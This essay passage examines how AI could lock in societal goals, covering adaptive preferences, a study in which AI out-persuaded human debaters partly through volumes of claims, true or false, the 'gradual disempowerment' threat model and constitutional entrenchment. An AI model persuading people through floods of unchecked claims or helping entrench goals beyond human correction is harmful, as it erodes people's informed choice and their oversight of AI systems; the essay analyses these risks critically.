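The Indian economist Amartya Sen gave a grimmer example from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one widow in forty did. Sen thought this was because people who have long been deprived learn to expect little, not because the widows were healthier. He therefore argued that a government should look at what people are able to do as well as how satisfied they say they are.

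Adapting is often harmless, and people who move to a colder country are better off if they get used to it. But their contentment doesn't prove that somebody chose the right temperature. Maturana traced goals to wants, and he saw that powerful people could set goals by producing those wants. Occupants who have come to want 20 °C are satisfied, but they are not in control as defined earlier, because they would have got 20 °C whatever they wanted.

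AI systems could strengthen this process by learning from wants they have helped form. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a cycle in which institutions influence users, users influence AI, and AI influences institutions, so that each slows change in the next. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that values and institutions hold each other in place, and that AI which follows people's present preferences reinforces both. It proposes aligning AI with people's aspirations instead, but somebody would then have to decide which aspirations count.

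### What AI persuasion adds

An AI system might also talk people out of their objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether their partner was an AI or a human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

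Relative to that group, the AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points. Randomly chosen members of the public raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3, although the debaters had helped to choose the topics and could win up to £1,000. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had outperformed them made no significant difference. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers by less than 7 pence.

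The AI systems' advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much information they provide. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuasion correlated closely with the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not they were true, and participants were poor at noticing false ones.

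When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also could not detect any effect on new donations about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. The room in the example, by contrast, stays at 20 °C all day. People who dealt with an AI regulator every day might be more like the room's occupants, but the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

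The study's conditions also differed greatly from those of government. Researchers told the AI systems what to argue, so no system was defending a target of its own. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, not ministers with advisers, opponents and weeks to decide. The study therefore doesn't show that an AI could persuade a parliament to keep a bad target, but it does give a parliament good reason to limit the length and speed of AI submissions, as many courts limit written arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that suppliers could bias a debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for, so a parliament should not rely on a single supplier for both sides.

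*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists how to tell genuine moral help from subtle manipulation as an open research question. Until somebody answers it, people changing their minds after talking to the regulator is weak evidence that the regulator was right.

### Would people in power still need to listen?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over society without a sudden AI takeover. People steer governments and markets deliberately as voters and consumers, but they also have influence because states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. If AI did nearly all the work, a state could live on taxes from AI profits and would have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would make them even richer.

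People could then keep a formal right to change the goals but have little power to enforce it. Chilean workers and truck owners could put pressure on Allende's government because the economy depended on their work. A strike would have much less effect on an economy that could run without the strikers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume technological progress will continue, although war, a shortage of chips or public opposition could interrupt it. This weakens the forecast, but the argument needs only enough progress to replace most human work. There is also evidence that influence does not depend only on usefulness. Pensioners have plenty of political power although few of them work or fight, and Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income. But pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners, and Norway was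 a democracy before it found oil. These examples suggest that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for a while, and that people should secure their rights while they are still useful to the state.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. The lack of a plan is a good reason to look for one, but it doesn't prove that the loss would be permanent.

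### Should some goals be hard to change?

Constitutional lawyers call a rule entrenched when it is harder to change than an ordinary law. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Germany's constitution of 1949, drafted after Nazi rule, forbids any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity.

Entrenchment can protect minorities from an AI system as well as from a police chief. For example, a rule might forbid any system to watch one ethnic group more closely than others without specific evidence. If a simple majority of voters can repeal the rule, a group that makes up 10% of the electorate needs support from another 40% to block repeal. If repeal takes two-thirds, it needs only about another 24%. Delay also guards against capture, because a faction that briefly controlled an easily adjustable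 system could rewrite every target in an afternoon, before anyone had organised against it. Chin and colleagues similarly warn that people can replace good goals with worse ones, and suggest that humanity's slowness in setting goals may be an advantage.

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution should expire after 19 years. He estimated that most of the adults who had adopted it would be dead by about then. Madison replied that later generations also benefit from what earlier ones build, and that regular expiry would cause turmoil. Both had a point, but Madison's argument supports stability more than it supports any particular goal. Until 1808, the US Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves and protected that clause from amendment.

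People who capture a government can use entrenchment too. Hungary's governing party had won two-thirds of the seats with about 53% of the vote, and in 2011 it adopted a constitution that required later parliaments to have a two-thirds majority to change basic rules on taxes and pensions. Elster had compared constitutional self-restraint to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, but he later stressed that people who write constitutions are often binding others.

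AI makes this old dispute more serious. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that constitutions and scriptures last for centuries partly because people can store and copy the texts unchanged, and suggests that advanced AI might allow binding commitments of indefinite length. Until now, even a fixed text has needed people to apply it. Judges have reinterpreted old clauses, and officials have refused to enforce cruel ones. An AI system that applied the founders' interpretation for ever would prevent both. Some promises arguably ought to last, such as an agreement never to start a nuclear war, but even the people who make a good promise can't foresee every case to which a machine would apply it.

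The case for entrenchment is therefore stronger for rights and the procedures for changing goals than for numerical targets. A right not to be tortured is unlikely to become a mistake because the economy has changed, but an emissions limit of 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide may need changing within a few years. For rights and procedures, a country could copy Sweden, which amends its constitution by two votes of parliament with a general election in between. Numerical targets could expire every ten years unless parliament renewed them. Parliament would have to decide in advance what happened if it failed to agree, since having no emissions limit is also a policy. None of these rules would help if nobody could stop the systems enforcing the old goal. Developers already revise their published rules for chatbots, but in that case the company holds the power to do so.

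### What would show that a goal is still open?

The most convincing evidence that the goals could still be changed would be a target that people had changed against the system's advice. Suppose a system recommends letting the richest tenth receive six times as much as the poorest tenth, and forecasts slower growth if the ratio is lower. Parliament hears the forecast and votes for five, and the system starts working towards five by the date set in the law. An independent office then confirms that incomes have moved. Klarna's change of course is weaker evidence, because the company reversed its own policy rather than overruling an AI system's advice about a goal.

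Parliament might turn out to be wrong, and growth might slow just as the system forecast. It could then go back to six, which would be further evidence that the goal was open. Without a dramatic reversal, there are smaller tests for each way in which a goal can become fixed:

| What might fix the goal | A practical test |
|---|---|
| **Nobody has authority to reopen it** | A citizen asks who can change the target, and that body must hold a vote within a year. |
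| **Officials depend on the system for information** | Economists with separate data and models propose targets that the system did not list. |
| **Replacement costs too much** | Staff run part of the service without the system for a week each year. |
| **People's wants have adapted** | Some districts try a different target for long enough to compare the two. |

A long record without any reversals would be suspicious, but harder to interpret. Suppose a system's advice on targets is wrong one time in twenty, and its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance of sixty good recommendations in a row is 0.95^60, or about 5%. A government that has accepted all sixty has therefore probably accepted at least one bad one, and auditors should ask whether anybody there could still recognize bad advice.
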